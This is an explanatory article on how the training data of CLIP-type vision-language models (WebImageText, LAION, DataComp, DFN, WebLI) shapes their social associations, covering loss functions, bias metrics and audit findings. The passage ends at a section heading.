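# How training data shapes the associations of CLIP-type models: curated corpora, web scraping and LAION

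## What an association is in a contrastive vision-language model, and how it is measured

A contrastive vision-language model is a neural network that places images and text in a shared space, so that an image and a caption that fits it lie close together. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation, and SigLIP is a later model of the same type from Google. People use these models to sort and search images, and developers build them into larger systems, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and chatbots that accept images.

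CLIP-type models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images and their captions from the web. The pairs that teach a model what a guitar looks like also teach it which people are described as criminals in captions and which faces appear with words of praise. It is hard to determine how much of this depends on the corpus, the full set of image-caption pairs used to train a model. OpenAI never released its corpus, WebImageText, but researchers can inspect the LAION corpora used to train many OpenCLIP models. The answer also depends on what counts as an association and how it is measured.

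### Two encoders and a batch of captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Both lists have the same length, so researchers can compare them directly, usually by cosine similarity. This runs from -1 to 1 and is higher when the two embeddings point in closer directions.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs. In a batch of N pairs there are N × N ways to match an image with a caption, and only N of them are real. The rest, over a billion in a batch of that size, are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders so that real pairs score high and wrong ones low. Write $v_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $e_j$ for that of caption $j$ and $\tau$ for a number called the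 temperature, and let $u_{ij}=\cos(v_i,e_j)/\tau$ be the scaled similarity of the two. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp u_{ii}}{\sum_{j}\exp u_{ij}}+\log\frac{\exp u_{ii}}{\sum_{j}\exp u_{ji}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The loss is symmetric because it includes both probabilities.

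The temperature, which the model learns during training, sets how much a small difference in cosine similarity affects the model's probabilities. If two captions score 0.25 and 0.24 against the same picture, the model splits its probability between them about 54 to 46 at a temperature of 0.07, where OpenAI's training started, and about 73 to 27 at 0.01, the lowest value OpenAI allowed.

SigLIP drops the competition within the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every pairing as its own yes-or-no question, whether this caption belongs to this image:

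$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,\cos(v_i,e_j)+b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and -1 for a mismatched one. The scale $t$ plays the same role as $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned offset. Because $b$ starts at -10, the untrained model classifies nearly every pair as mismatched, which is nearly always correct. The formula in the body of the SigLIP paper subtracts $b$, while its pseudocode adds it; only the pseudocode makes sense with a negative starting value.

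After training, either kind of model can classify pictures into categories it was not explicitly trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the model picks the caption closest to the picture. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. With SigLIP, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), the usual practice is still to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one across the candidate labels, and the offset $b$ cancels out. Both models have to choose from the list they are given, so if it contains only "thief" and "gorilla", every portrait gets one of those two labels.

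### From captions to closeness

Neither loss has a term for sex, race or age. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) point out in *Data Matters Most* that any social signal therefore has to come in through the text. For example, suppose a hypothetical corpus has 1,000 captioned photos, 500 of women and 500 of men. The word "nurse" appears in 20 captions, 16 of them under photos of women.

Each time one of those 20 captions appears in a batch, training pulls its embedding toward that of its own image, which shows a woman four times in five. Training also pushes the caption away from the other images in the batch, but those are a cross-section of the corpus, about half women and half men, so the push favors neither. Over many batches, "nurse" moves toward the visual features that the photos of women share. The image encoder learns these features because telling women from men helps it match other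 captions, such as those containing "mother", "bride" or "his", to their images. By the end of training, "nurse" is closer to a plain portrait of a woman than to one of a man, even when neither portrait shows a uniform or a hospital.

There is a formal version of this. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a proof that CLIP's loss is lowest when the scaled similarity $g$ of an image $x$ and a text $y$ equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

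$$g^*(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{const}$$

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance. In the made-up corpus, 10 "nurse" captions would be expected for women and 10 for men by chance, but the actual counts are 16 and 4. This gives ln(16/10) = 0.47 for women and ln(4/10) = -0.92 for men, a gap of 1.39. Since CLIP's scaled similarity is the cosine divided by the temperature, that gap corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.097 at a temperature of 0.07, and only 0.014 at 0.01. A fourfold difference in the captions can therefore appear as a very small difference in raw cosines, which is one reason researchers rescale them.

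The calculation is idealised, since it treats all photos of women as one item and "nurse" as a whole caption. Uesaka and colleagues also note that real encoders may miss the optimum, because the optimisation is hard and a cosine between two points cannot express every pattern of similarity. Associations can also form indirectly. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a corpus balanced so that "pilot" occurs equally often with men and women. The word may still end up closer to men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

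### What counts as an association

An association is a systematic difference in how close a word or phrase lies to one set of images compared with another. A cosine similarity of 0.22 between "criminal" and photos of young men can't show an association without the figure for another group. The difference must also hold across the images, rather than come from a single odd photo. The definition is neutral. "Mother" should lie closer to pictures of women, and a model that places flowers close to pleasant words has also learned an association.

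Recognition accuracy is separate from association. A model might name the doctor correctly in every hospital photo while still placing "doctor" slightly closer to portraits of men than to portraits of women. It might also be very poor at recognising some group's wedding dress without associating that group with anything bad. Making the model unable to detect group membership would remove the association, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider the loss too great, since such a model might no longer tell "father" from "mother" in a caption.

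Under-representation is different from association, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define a measure for each. Representation bias in a corpus is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and its target share. If 80% of the images show men and the target is half, the bias is 0.30. Association bias is the largest gap between how often a label occurs with a group and how often it occurs without it. For "nurse" in the made-up corpus, that is 3.2% minus 0.8%, or 0.024. Representation bias can change while association bias stays the same. If half the women were removed from that corpus, along with half of their "nurse" captions, women would become a minority, but "nurse" would still be four times as common among them, so the 1.39 gap in mutual information would not change.

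The distinction is less clear in trained models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also define a representation bias for models, which is the tendency to favor one group when a picture contains no evidence about any. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) measured it on pictures of random objects such as cars. One size of the original SigLIP favored "men" over "women" more than 85% of the time, a bias of 35.5%. The matching SigLIP 2 model, for which Google filtered the training data to reduce such biases, had a bias of 7.3%, though other changes to the training recipe may explain part of the drop. By the definition used here, a tendency to match cars with "men" is itself an association, whatever mix of captions and numbers of men and women in the training data produced it.

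"Nurse" can end up near women in a model without any engineer intending it, so a measured association is not evidence of intent. Developers can still be responsible for an unintended association, because they choose the corpus, the filters and often the labels.

### Two measures based on distance

The most direct measure takes one word and two sets of images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, take a word $c$, a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men. They work out the word's average cosine similarity to each set, $m_F$ and $m_M$, and the standard deviation $\mathrm{SD}$ of its cosines with all the images together, and combine them as

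$$d(c)=\frac{m_F-m_M}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

The numerator is the raw association, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the cosines, which measures their typical spread. For example, if "nurse" has cosines of 0.26 and 0.22 with two photos of women, and 0.24 and 0.20 with two photos of men, the means are 0.24 and 0.22. The difference is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.0224, and $d$ is 0.89. With groups of equal size, this version of $d$ cannot exceed 2.

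Dividing by the spread makes words and models comparable, but it also makes the result depend on how varied the photos are. If the cosines change to 0.245 and 0.235 for the women and 0.225 and 0.215 for the men, the means and the raw difference stay the same, yet $d$ doubles to 1.79. A set of uniform studio portraits can thus give a larger effect than a set of holiday snaps with the same raw difference. Another weakness is that if the photos of women happen to be sharper and lie closer to text in general, every word will seem more strongly associated with women.

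The embedding association test deals with that problem by using two opposed sets of words. It descends from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted it to word embeddings in 2017, and versions for images followed. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, who applied it to 131 CLIP models, define it for two target groups $X$ and $Y$ and two attribute sets $A$ and $B$, usually pleasant and unpleasant:

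$$s(w)=\bar c_A(w)-\bar c_B(w)$$

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}$$

Each picture $w$ first gets a score, $s$, which is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant words, $\bar c_A(w)$, minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones, $\bar c_B(w)$. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose one portrait of a young person averages 0.25 with pleasant words and 0.21 with unpleasant ones, so $s$ is 0.04, and a second averages 0.23 and 0.22, so $s$ is 0.01. Two portraits of old people average 0.24 and 0.22, and 0.21 and 0.22, so their scores are 0.02 and -0.01. The group means are 0.025 and 0.005, and dividing the difference between them by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.018, gives a $d$ of 1.11. If one group's photos are closer to all text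 by the same amount, the subtraction in $s$ removes that difference.

Ghate and colleagues order the groups so that a positive $d$ agrees with a documented human stereotype: flowers are more pleasant than insects, young people than old people, European Americans than African Americans, and women than men. A positive $d$ on the gender test therefore means that women are more strongly associated with pleasantness than men are.

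The choice of words and images also affects the results. Ghate and colleagues replaced the older pleasant and unpleasant items with words and images that people had rated for pleasantness. The share of their 3,406 results with an effect of at least 0.2 rose from 67.9% to 70.2%, and the variance of the results from text-only tests fell by a third. The overall pattern was therefore similar, but any single score from the older text tests contained a good deal of noise.

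Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, applied the test indirectly. They collected 1,260 photos through Google searches for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine world regions, used CLIP to assign an adjective and an occupation to each, and then tested whether these labels lay closer to male or to female words. For the Arabic searches, CLIP assigned "knowledgeable" to 22 of 70 men and "modest" to 19 of 70 women. This kind of score combines the association between face and label with the association between label and gendered word, so it cannot show which of them is stereotyped.

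### Counting labels

Users of a classifier see its labels, not the cosine similarities behind them, and the first audit of CLIP counted labels. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, nearly all at OpenAI, gave the model 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a set of face photos labelled by race, sex and age. For each portrait, CLIP chose among 14 combinations of race and sex, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person").

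The model put 4.9% of all portraits in a non-human class. The rate was about 14% for Black people and under 8% for every other group. The model gave crime labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. By race, the crime-label rates were 24.9% for White portraits, 24.4% for Indian, 19.7% for Middle Eastern, 16.4% for Black, 10.8% for Latino, 4.4% for Southeast Asian and 1.3% for East Asian. Later summaries of the audit might lead readers to expect a different pattern.

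CLIP gave 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 a criminal or non-human label. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list of labels, the figure fell to 14.7%, although the embeddings were the same. For photos of members of the US Congress, the labels also depended on the threshold. CLIP's top labels for both sexes were words like "lawmaker" at a strict threshold, but at a looser one "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The researchers presented these findings as exploratory. Mandal and colleagues later criticised the audit as ad hoc and tied to race categories that derive from the US census.

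Later work puts such counts into a formula. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of groups $A$ and $B$ that receive a given label, Al Sahili and colleagues define Max Skew as

$$S_{A,B}=\max\left(\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_B},\ \frac{|p_B-p_A|}{p_A}\right)$$

which is just the larger share divided by the smaller, minus one. Their own illustration has a model that labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men "criminal". The two fractions are 0.04/0.08 = 0.50 and 0.04/0.12 = 0.33, so Max Skew is 0.50: the label falls on Black men 50% more often. Alongside it they report the harm rate, the plain share of all images that receive the label. In this example, with groups of equal size, it is 10%.

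The second figure is necessary because Max Skew can become very large when the label is rare. Say a model calls 3 in 1,000 portraits from one group criminal and 1 in 1,000 from the other. Max Skew is 2.0, four times the value in the first example, because of a difference of two photographs. If the second group has none, the measure is undefined. The same happens in Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 data. Crime labels were assigned to 24.9% of White portraits and 1.3% of East Asian portraits, which gives a skew of about 18. For the non-human labels, the East Asian rate was 0.0%, so the skew is undefined. For race, Al Sahili and colleagues average over all pairs of groups, which lets a single low rate dominate. In the 2021 crime figures, the average skew over all 21 pairs is about 4.5, but it falls to 1.5 without the East Asian portraits.

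Two of Al Sahili and colleagues' results show why the choice of measure matters. On FairFace portraits, a large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B had a gender skew of 2.65 for crime labels, against 0.23 for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size. OpenAI's model was far fairer by that measure, but it gave crime labels to 13% of the portraits, against 3% for the OpenCLIP model. Neither figure settles which model is worse, and an audit that reports only the skew leaves out how often a model applies the labels.

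### The same model, other photographs

All these measures test the model on a set of photos, called probe images, and the result may depend on the photos as much as on the model. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) study this most directly in *From Global to Local*. They searched a collection of 4,614 photos of people for clusters of similar photos that 29 CLIP models all agreed on, and found five: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. They then ranked the models by gender bias on the whole collection and again within each cluster.

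A model's overall rank for gender bias mostly did not match its rank within a cluster of photos. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 for watermarked photos, but 0.29 for music, 0.16 for walking, -0.01 for sports and -0.12 for guitars, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photos with guitars. Results for skin tone were similar.

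This test has two limits. It measures bias as a gap in how well the model finds the right caption for men and for women, so strictly it concerns accuracy rather than association. And some clusters may hold little more than 100 photos, so chance could change the ranking of the 29 models. Still, measures of association also depend on the choice of images. Al Sahili and colleagues ran their crime test on FairFace, which has only cropped faces, and on PATA, which has photos of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. They compared two large OpenCLIP models, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B. The LAION-2B model had the greater gender skew on FairFace (2.65 against 2.18) but the smaller on PATA (1.24 against 3.10), so the two sets give opposite answers on whether the larger corpus made the skew worse. Girrbach and colleagues compared a model's gender associations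 with the captions it learned from. The captions accounted for 71% of the variation when the probe images came from the training corpus, and for 57% and 64% with two outside sets.

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether bias in a CLIP model carries over into systems built on top of it. They chose ten models of similar accuracy, joined each to the same frozen language model, and trained the combinations to answer questions about images and write captions. Across 28 comparisons of bias before and after this training, the strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. They suspect that the frozen language model draws all the image encoders toward one representation. Consistent with this, the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. But with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the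 study could easily have missed a moderate carry-over.

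## Curated and web-scraped corpora: how the main datasets were made

WebImageText and LAION differ less than their reputations as curated and scraped corpora suggest. Both consist of image-text pairs from the public internet that were selected by software. LAION used OpenAI's own CLIP, which had learned from WebImageText which captions fit which pictures. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless describes OpenAI's training data as closed and curated, and counts LAION's own among the "uncurated" datasets.

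### Four meanings of "curated"

A dataset is curated in the strictest sense when a person has looked at every item. Hired workers accepted or rejected candidate pictures for ImageNet, and annotators wrote the captions for MS-COCO, a dataset of 330,000 image-text pairs. At five seconds a pair, checking 400 million pairs would take about 280 years of full-time work, and none of the web-scale corpora described below was checked this way.

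Selection by a list of queries takes much less work. A program keeps an image-text pair if the text contains a word or phrase on the list, without examining the image. In selection by a model's score, a neural network embeds the image and the caption, and the program keeps the pair if their embeddings are similar enough. Editing changes the captions a model learns from, for instance by removing people's names.

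Researchers use the word "curated" loosely. Ghate and colleagues, for example, call Merged2B, the corpus used to train the EVA-CLIP models, carefully curated, though they describe it as a combination of several data sources. How each corpus was made is therefore more informative than whether it is called curated.

| Corpus | Size | Source of images and text | What selected the pairs | Edits | What outsiders can get |
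|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebImageText (OpenAI) | 400 million pairs | Unnamed public internet sources | About 500,000 queries, up to 20,000 pairs each | None described | Nothing |
| LAION-400M, LAION-2B, LAION-5B | 400 million, 2.32 billion and 5.85 billion pairs | Common Crawl, alt text | Similarity score, from OpenAI's CLIP for English | None described | Links, captions, scores |
| Conceptual 12M (Google) | 12.4 million pairs | Web pages, alt text | Rules, plus overlap with automatic image tags | A generic token in place of people's names | The dataset |
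| YFCC100M (Yahoo) | 99.2 million photos, 0.8 million videos | Flickr; users' titles, descriptions and tags | Open licence; preference for videos and photos with a location | None described | Links and metadata |
| CommonPool (DataComp) | 12.8 billion pairs | Common Crawl, alt text | Safety filters, then random sampling | Blurred faces | Links, captions, CLIP features |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion pairs | CommonPool | CLIP score and closeness to ImageNet pictures | Blurred faces | The selection |
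| DFN-2B, DFN-5B (Apple) | About 2 and 5 billion pairs | CommonPool; for DFN-5B, 30 billion more web images | Score from a specially trained filter | None beyond CommonPool's | DFN-2B, but not the filter's main training data |
| MetaCLIP (Meta) | 400 million pairs; later versions up to 2.5 billion | Common Crawl | OpenAI's query list, rebuilt, with a cap per entry | None described | Code and word counts |
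| WebLI (Google) | 10 billion images, 12 billion alt texts | Public web, 109 languages | For one model, the top-scoring tenth | Added text read from the images | A datasheet |

### What alt text is for

Most of these corpora take their captions from alt text, which web developers attach to an image for when it can't be seen. A screen reader may read it aloud to a blind visitor, and a search engine may use it to index the page without analysing the picture. Shops and stock-photo sites therefore have a reason to fill it with popular search terms. Schuhmann and colleagues, drawing on an earlier audit by Abeba Birhane and others, acknowledge that alt text can be search-engine spam, an incoherent list of keywords or corrupted text. When they searched LAION-5B for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the first result had the caption "sun snow dog". Software could not identify the language of 1.27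 billion of the dataset's captions, many of which are names of products and places.

In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) asked two annotators to rate how well such captions fit their pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators rated 100 pairs from the corpus, which had already passed several filters, and gave 76.6% a 4 or a 5. This suggests that around a quarter of the captions describe their picture only loosely or not at all. Training gives such captions the same weight as careful descriptions, even if they are just strings of hashtags. With so few pairs rated, the 76.6% figure could be several points off.

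The LAION and DataComp pipelines both start with images that have alt text, so images without it never reach the filters. LAION also discards texts of fewer than five characters. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rule like this would remove "dog", which is a good caption.

Text from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, often doesn't describe the photo. Radford and colleagues considered training on YFCC100M, a dataset of 100 million Flickr photos, but found that many titles were automatic file names, such as a date and time followed by ".JPG", and that some descriptions held camera exposure settings. Keeping only photos with a title or description in natural English reduced the dataset to 15 million photos.

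### WebImageText and its reconstruction

OpenAI built WebImageText instead. Radford and colleagues describe its construction in a few sentences. They searched "publicly available sources on the Internet", which they do not name, for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries. The list of queries began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They added two-word phrases whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. They took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The dataset has 400 million pairs, an average of 800 per query, so most queries must have fallen far short of that limit.

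Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to follow this description exactly and called the result MetaCLIP. Their 500,000-item list has 251,465 single words, 100,646 phrases, 61,235 Wikipedia article titles and 86,654 WordNet entries. They had to guess at some of it because OpenAI gave no cut-off for the phrases. They also could not find search volumes for Wikipedia titles, so they used page views on 26 random days. They took the images from Common Crawl because nobody outside OpenAI knows the original source.

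Xu and colleagues found 1.6 billion pairs whose text matched at least one entry, with an average of 3.5 matches per text. The matches were very uneven. About 114,000 entries had none, while the 16,000 commonest accounted for some 95% of the total. "Photo" alone had 54 million. The researchers therefore sampled each common entry down to about 20,000 pairs and kept every pair for the rest. A caption that matches only "photo" has a 1 in 2,700 chance of staying in, while one that also contains a rare entry is certain to stay. (They write that only 20,000 texts with "photo" remain, but under their own sampling rule more get in through their other words.)

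With the smallest model and the same amount of training, this balancing raised accuracy on ImageNet from 60.8%, for pairs that only matched the list, to 65.5%. OpenAI's WebImageText gave 63.4% and LAION-400M 60.0%. The balanced result is close enough to OpenAI's to make the reconstruction plausible, though two corpora can produce similar accuracy from quite different pictures.

There is little reason to expect balancing to also weaken stereotypes, because the cap changes how often a word appears but not the mix of pictures that appear with it. Suppose "nurse" had 2 million matches, four-fifths of them with photos of women. A random sample of 20,000 would still have about 16,000 photos of women and 4,000 of men, so the model would learn from the same four-to-one ratio. The other words in the captions could shift the ratio somewhat in either direction.

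Xu and colleagues say the method avoids the biases of filters and minimizes human assumptions. That is fair in comparison with a neural network whose selection criteria nobody can list. But the list still depends on what Wikipedia's editors write about and what its readers look up, and the corpus excludes any image-text pair whose text matches no entry on it.

### How LAION descends from WebImageText

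*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) presents the first LAION corpus as a community effort, and volunteers lent their own computers to the project. For LAION-5B, the group extracted image links and alt text from Common Crawl's records of web pages, sorted the texts by language, and downloaded the images using about 300 small cloud machines at a time. It then removed very small files and potentially malicious or redundant images. The term "scraped" accurately describes the process up to this point.

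The group then scored each English pair with OpenAI's smallest Vision Transformer version of CLIP and the other pairs with a multilingual version, and discarded every pair that scored below a threshold. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, this removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion.

CLIP learned to match images with captions from WebImageText, OpenAI's corpus, and LAION kept only the web-scraped pairs that CLIP scored as good matches. Xu and colleagues describe such filtering as a way of distilling the information in WebImageText. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of CLIP filtering, notes that LAION imitates WebImageText while using the original model as its filter. The two corpora are therefore related, and if OpenAI's CLIP and an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION share an association, the filter may be part of the reason.

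Unlike WebImageText, LAION was built without a query list or a cap on common words, so the frequency of "photo" in it depends on the web and the filter. The filter could also keep pairs that were not in WebImageText, as long as CLIP, which was trained on WebImageText, scored the image and text as similar enough.

CommonPool, like LAION, was filtered with the help of CLIP. It is the raw material for DataComp, a competition in which the training procedure stays fixed and participants try to choose the best data. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, began with about 88 billion links with alt text, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion pairs. They removed the 19% that their classifiers judged unsafe, using CLIP's embeddings to detect explicit images. They also removed near-copies of test images, then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random and blurred the faces.

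DataComp-1B contains the image-text pairs that passed two filters. The first kept pairs whose scores from a larger OpenAI CLIP model were in the top 30%. The second grouped the pool's images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings and kept the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. Human judgement therefore influenced DataComp-1B indirectly, because people had approved the ImageNet images years earlier for another purpose.

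An experiment by Gadre and colleagues helps to separate the effect of a dataset's source from the effect of its filter. They applied LAION's selection rule to CommonPool and trained one model on 130 million of the pairs that passed, then trained another on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B. The first model reached 55.3% accuracy on ImageNet and the second reached 55.7%. With the same filter, which team had gathered the data from Common Crawl made almost no difference to accuracy, but the experiment did not measure associations.

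Apple's DFN-2B relied more on human inspection, but only of the data used to train its filter. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and trained a small model on a private collection of 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. After further training on ImageNet and two captioning datasets, they used this model to score CommonPool. The top 15%, two billion pairs, became DFN-2B without anyone checking them.

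Fang and colleagues also showed that a good filter does not need OpenAI's model. Starting the filter from random weights instead of OpenAI's lowered the final ImageNet accuracy from 67.8% to 67.4%. A filter trained only on public data (Conceptual 12M, Conceptual 3M and 15 million stock photos from Shutterstock) selected slightly better training data than OpenAI's CLIP, at 59.1% against 57.8%. Most large public corpora descend from WebImageText because OpenAI's model was available and worked well enough.

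### Conceptual 12M, YFCC and WebLI

Google's Conceptual 12M is the larger successor to Conceptual Captions, which has 3.3 million image-text pairs with heavily rewritten alt text. In the earlier dataset, software replaced names with general terms, so that both "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" became "actor", and also removed dates and replaced digits. For Conceptual 12M, Changpinyo and colleagues dropped most of this rewriting and loosened the filters. "Mehndi", the South Asian art of henna decoration, went from 3 occurrences in the smaller dataset to 9,218 in the larger one, and "Zanzibar" from none to 1,138.

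The one edit they kept was for privacy. Software detected people's names and replaced them with a generic person token, which changed about 25% of the captions. The rest of each caption stayed the same, so the caption for a picture from a sumo tournament still describes the person as the first US president to attend. A model trained on this corpus has little chance to learn a celebrity's name, but it can learn which faces go with "president". The older scheme would have added occupations when it edited captions, so the switch to a generic token made "actor", "artist" and "player" less common.

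Selection was automatic here too. A caption had to contain a noun and a determiner (a word such as "the" or "a") and share words with the tags that Google's image-recognition service gave the picture. Changpinyo and colleagues also looked at which words occur near terms for gender, age and ethnicity, and reported no large biases. Since they compared words only with other words, they could not tell whether "nurse" appears mostly with pictures of women.

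YFCC100M comes closest to a plain sample, but only of Flickr. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, collected photos and videos that users had uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. They excluded screenshots and included as many videos and photos with a known location as they could, which came to about half of the collection. They drew the rest at random. The collection closely resembles a random sample of public Flickr uploads in content, date and country, but Flickr's users are hardly representative of the world's population. The cities where the most users took pictures were London, Paris, Tokyo, New York, San Francisco and Hong Kong, and nearly all of the 25 most common cameras were digital SLRs.

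The name of the 15-million-photo subset is ambiguous because two versions are in use, OpenAI's and a later one by the makers of the DeCLIP model. *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reports that English words make up 72% of the text in OpenAI's version and 92% in the DeCLIP version. The same kind of CLIP model scored 26.1% when trained on OpenAI's version and 32.8% when trained on the DeCLIP version.

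Google's WebLI has the most images of these corpora after CommonPool and is the most multilingual. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLI*, gathered its images and alt text from the public web and used software to extract any text visible in the images, which produced another 29 billion image-text pairs. To train PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of the image and alt-text pairs, about a billion.

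### When the selector sees the picture

Whether images are chosen by their text or by their content may affect a model's associations more than whether the dataset is "curated" or "scraped". Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, studied this by making a second ImageNet out of LAION-400M. The original ImageNet was made by searching for images on Flickr and having human workers look at the results. For the new version, called LAIONet, Shirali and Hardt selected images by their captions alone. They first found 21 million image-text pairs whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet category, then kept those whose caption was close in meaning to the category's dictionary definition. The second step was needed because "puma", for example, usually means the sports brand on the web. A few more exclusions left 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

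Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet's images than on ImageNet's. CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only 2%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. LAIONet's images were more varied, resembling one another significantly less than ImageNet's did in almost two-thirds of the categories.

Shirali and Hardt explain this with a simple model of selection. Let $X$ be the image, $T$ its text and $S=1$ the event that the pair is selected. If the selector uses only the text, then

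$$p(X\mid T=t,\ S=1)=p(X\mid T=t)$$

That is, among all images with the caption $t$, the selected ones look like the rest. If selectors see the image, the equation may not hold, because they can prefer pictures that look typical.

They tested this in three ways. First, they used ImageNetV2, a later imitation of ImageNet with versions that differ in how many workers agreed on each picture. The version with the least agreement (73% on average) was about as varied as LAIONet, and the one with the most (93%) was closer to ImageNet. Second, they used ImageNet-Captions, in which Alex Fang and others restored the original Flickr text for about a third of ImageNet. Some of that text fitted many other categories better than the picture's own, so text alone could not explain the choice. Third, they found the LAION caption most similar to each of these Flickr texts. The pictures with those captions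 were again more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of categories.

The study concerns categories of objects, but the same reasoning applies to people. Careful human inspection can make a corpus more stereotyped than the web it came from. In a set of 20 photos captioned "nurse", 16 might show women and 4 might show men. A text rule that picks half of them will on average pick 8 women and 2 men, which keeps the ratio of women to men at 4. If human selectors instead accept 90% of the women and only 60% of the men, because the men look less like their idea of a nurse, on average 14.4 women and 2.4 men remain, and the ratio rises to 6.

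LAION has this problem too, because the CLIP filter had already scored every image. The equation holds for the step from LAION-400M to LAIONet, but not for the earlier step from Common Crawl to LAION-400M. Shirali and Hardt's comparison shows that ImageNet's selectors narrowed the range of pictures more than CLIP's threshold did, but not how much the threshold narrowed it.

### What outsiders cannot check

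OpenAI has still not released WebImageText, the corpus it used to train CLIP, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). With LAION, a researcher can count how often "criminal" appears in captions of pictures of young men and compare the count with what a model learned. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for CLIP. In the 2021 audit, CLIP gave crime labels to a quarter of the portraits of White people, but outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was the captions, the training or the test. They also cannot retrain CLIP on the same corpus with one thing changed, which would be the most direct test of what the corpus contributes.

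The same is true of SigLIP and WebLI. The filtering Google used to reduce bias in SigLIP 2 may well have worked as described, but only Google can compare the filtered data with the original.

A public dataset can also depend on unreleased data. Anyone can inspect the image-text pairs in DFN-2B, but the human-verified captions used to train Apple's filter for it are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether a group is rare in DFN-2B because it was rare in those captions. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) had to train its reconstruction of the filter on Conceptual 12M instead.

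The open corpora LAION and CommonPool consist of links, which makes them unstable. LAION later withdrew its original release because of harmful content, and individual pictures also disappear as websites change. Gadre and colleagues obtained usable pairs from only 42% of the links they tried. Two teams that download the same list a year apart will train on somewhat different corpora. A link can also lead to a new picture under the old caption, so DataComp provides a digital fingerprint of each image that lets later users detect the change.

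## What LAION's images and captions say about groups of people

The first audit of LAION-400M came out within weeks of the dataset's release and relied mainly on a search page. The most thorough audit so far labelled about 200 million people in the pictures. Together, the audits found captions that link some groups with pornography and others with crime, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these findings than for others.

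### Searching for everyday words

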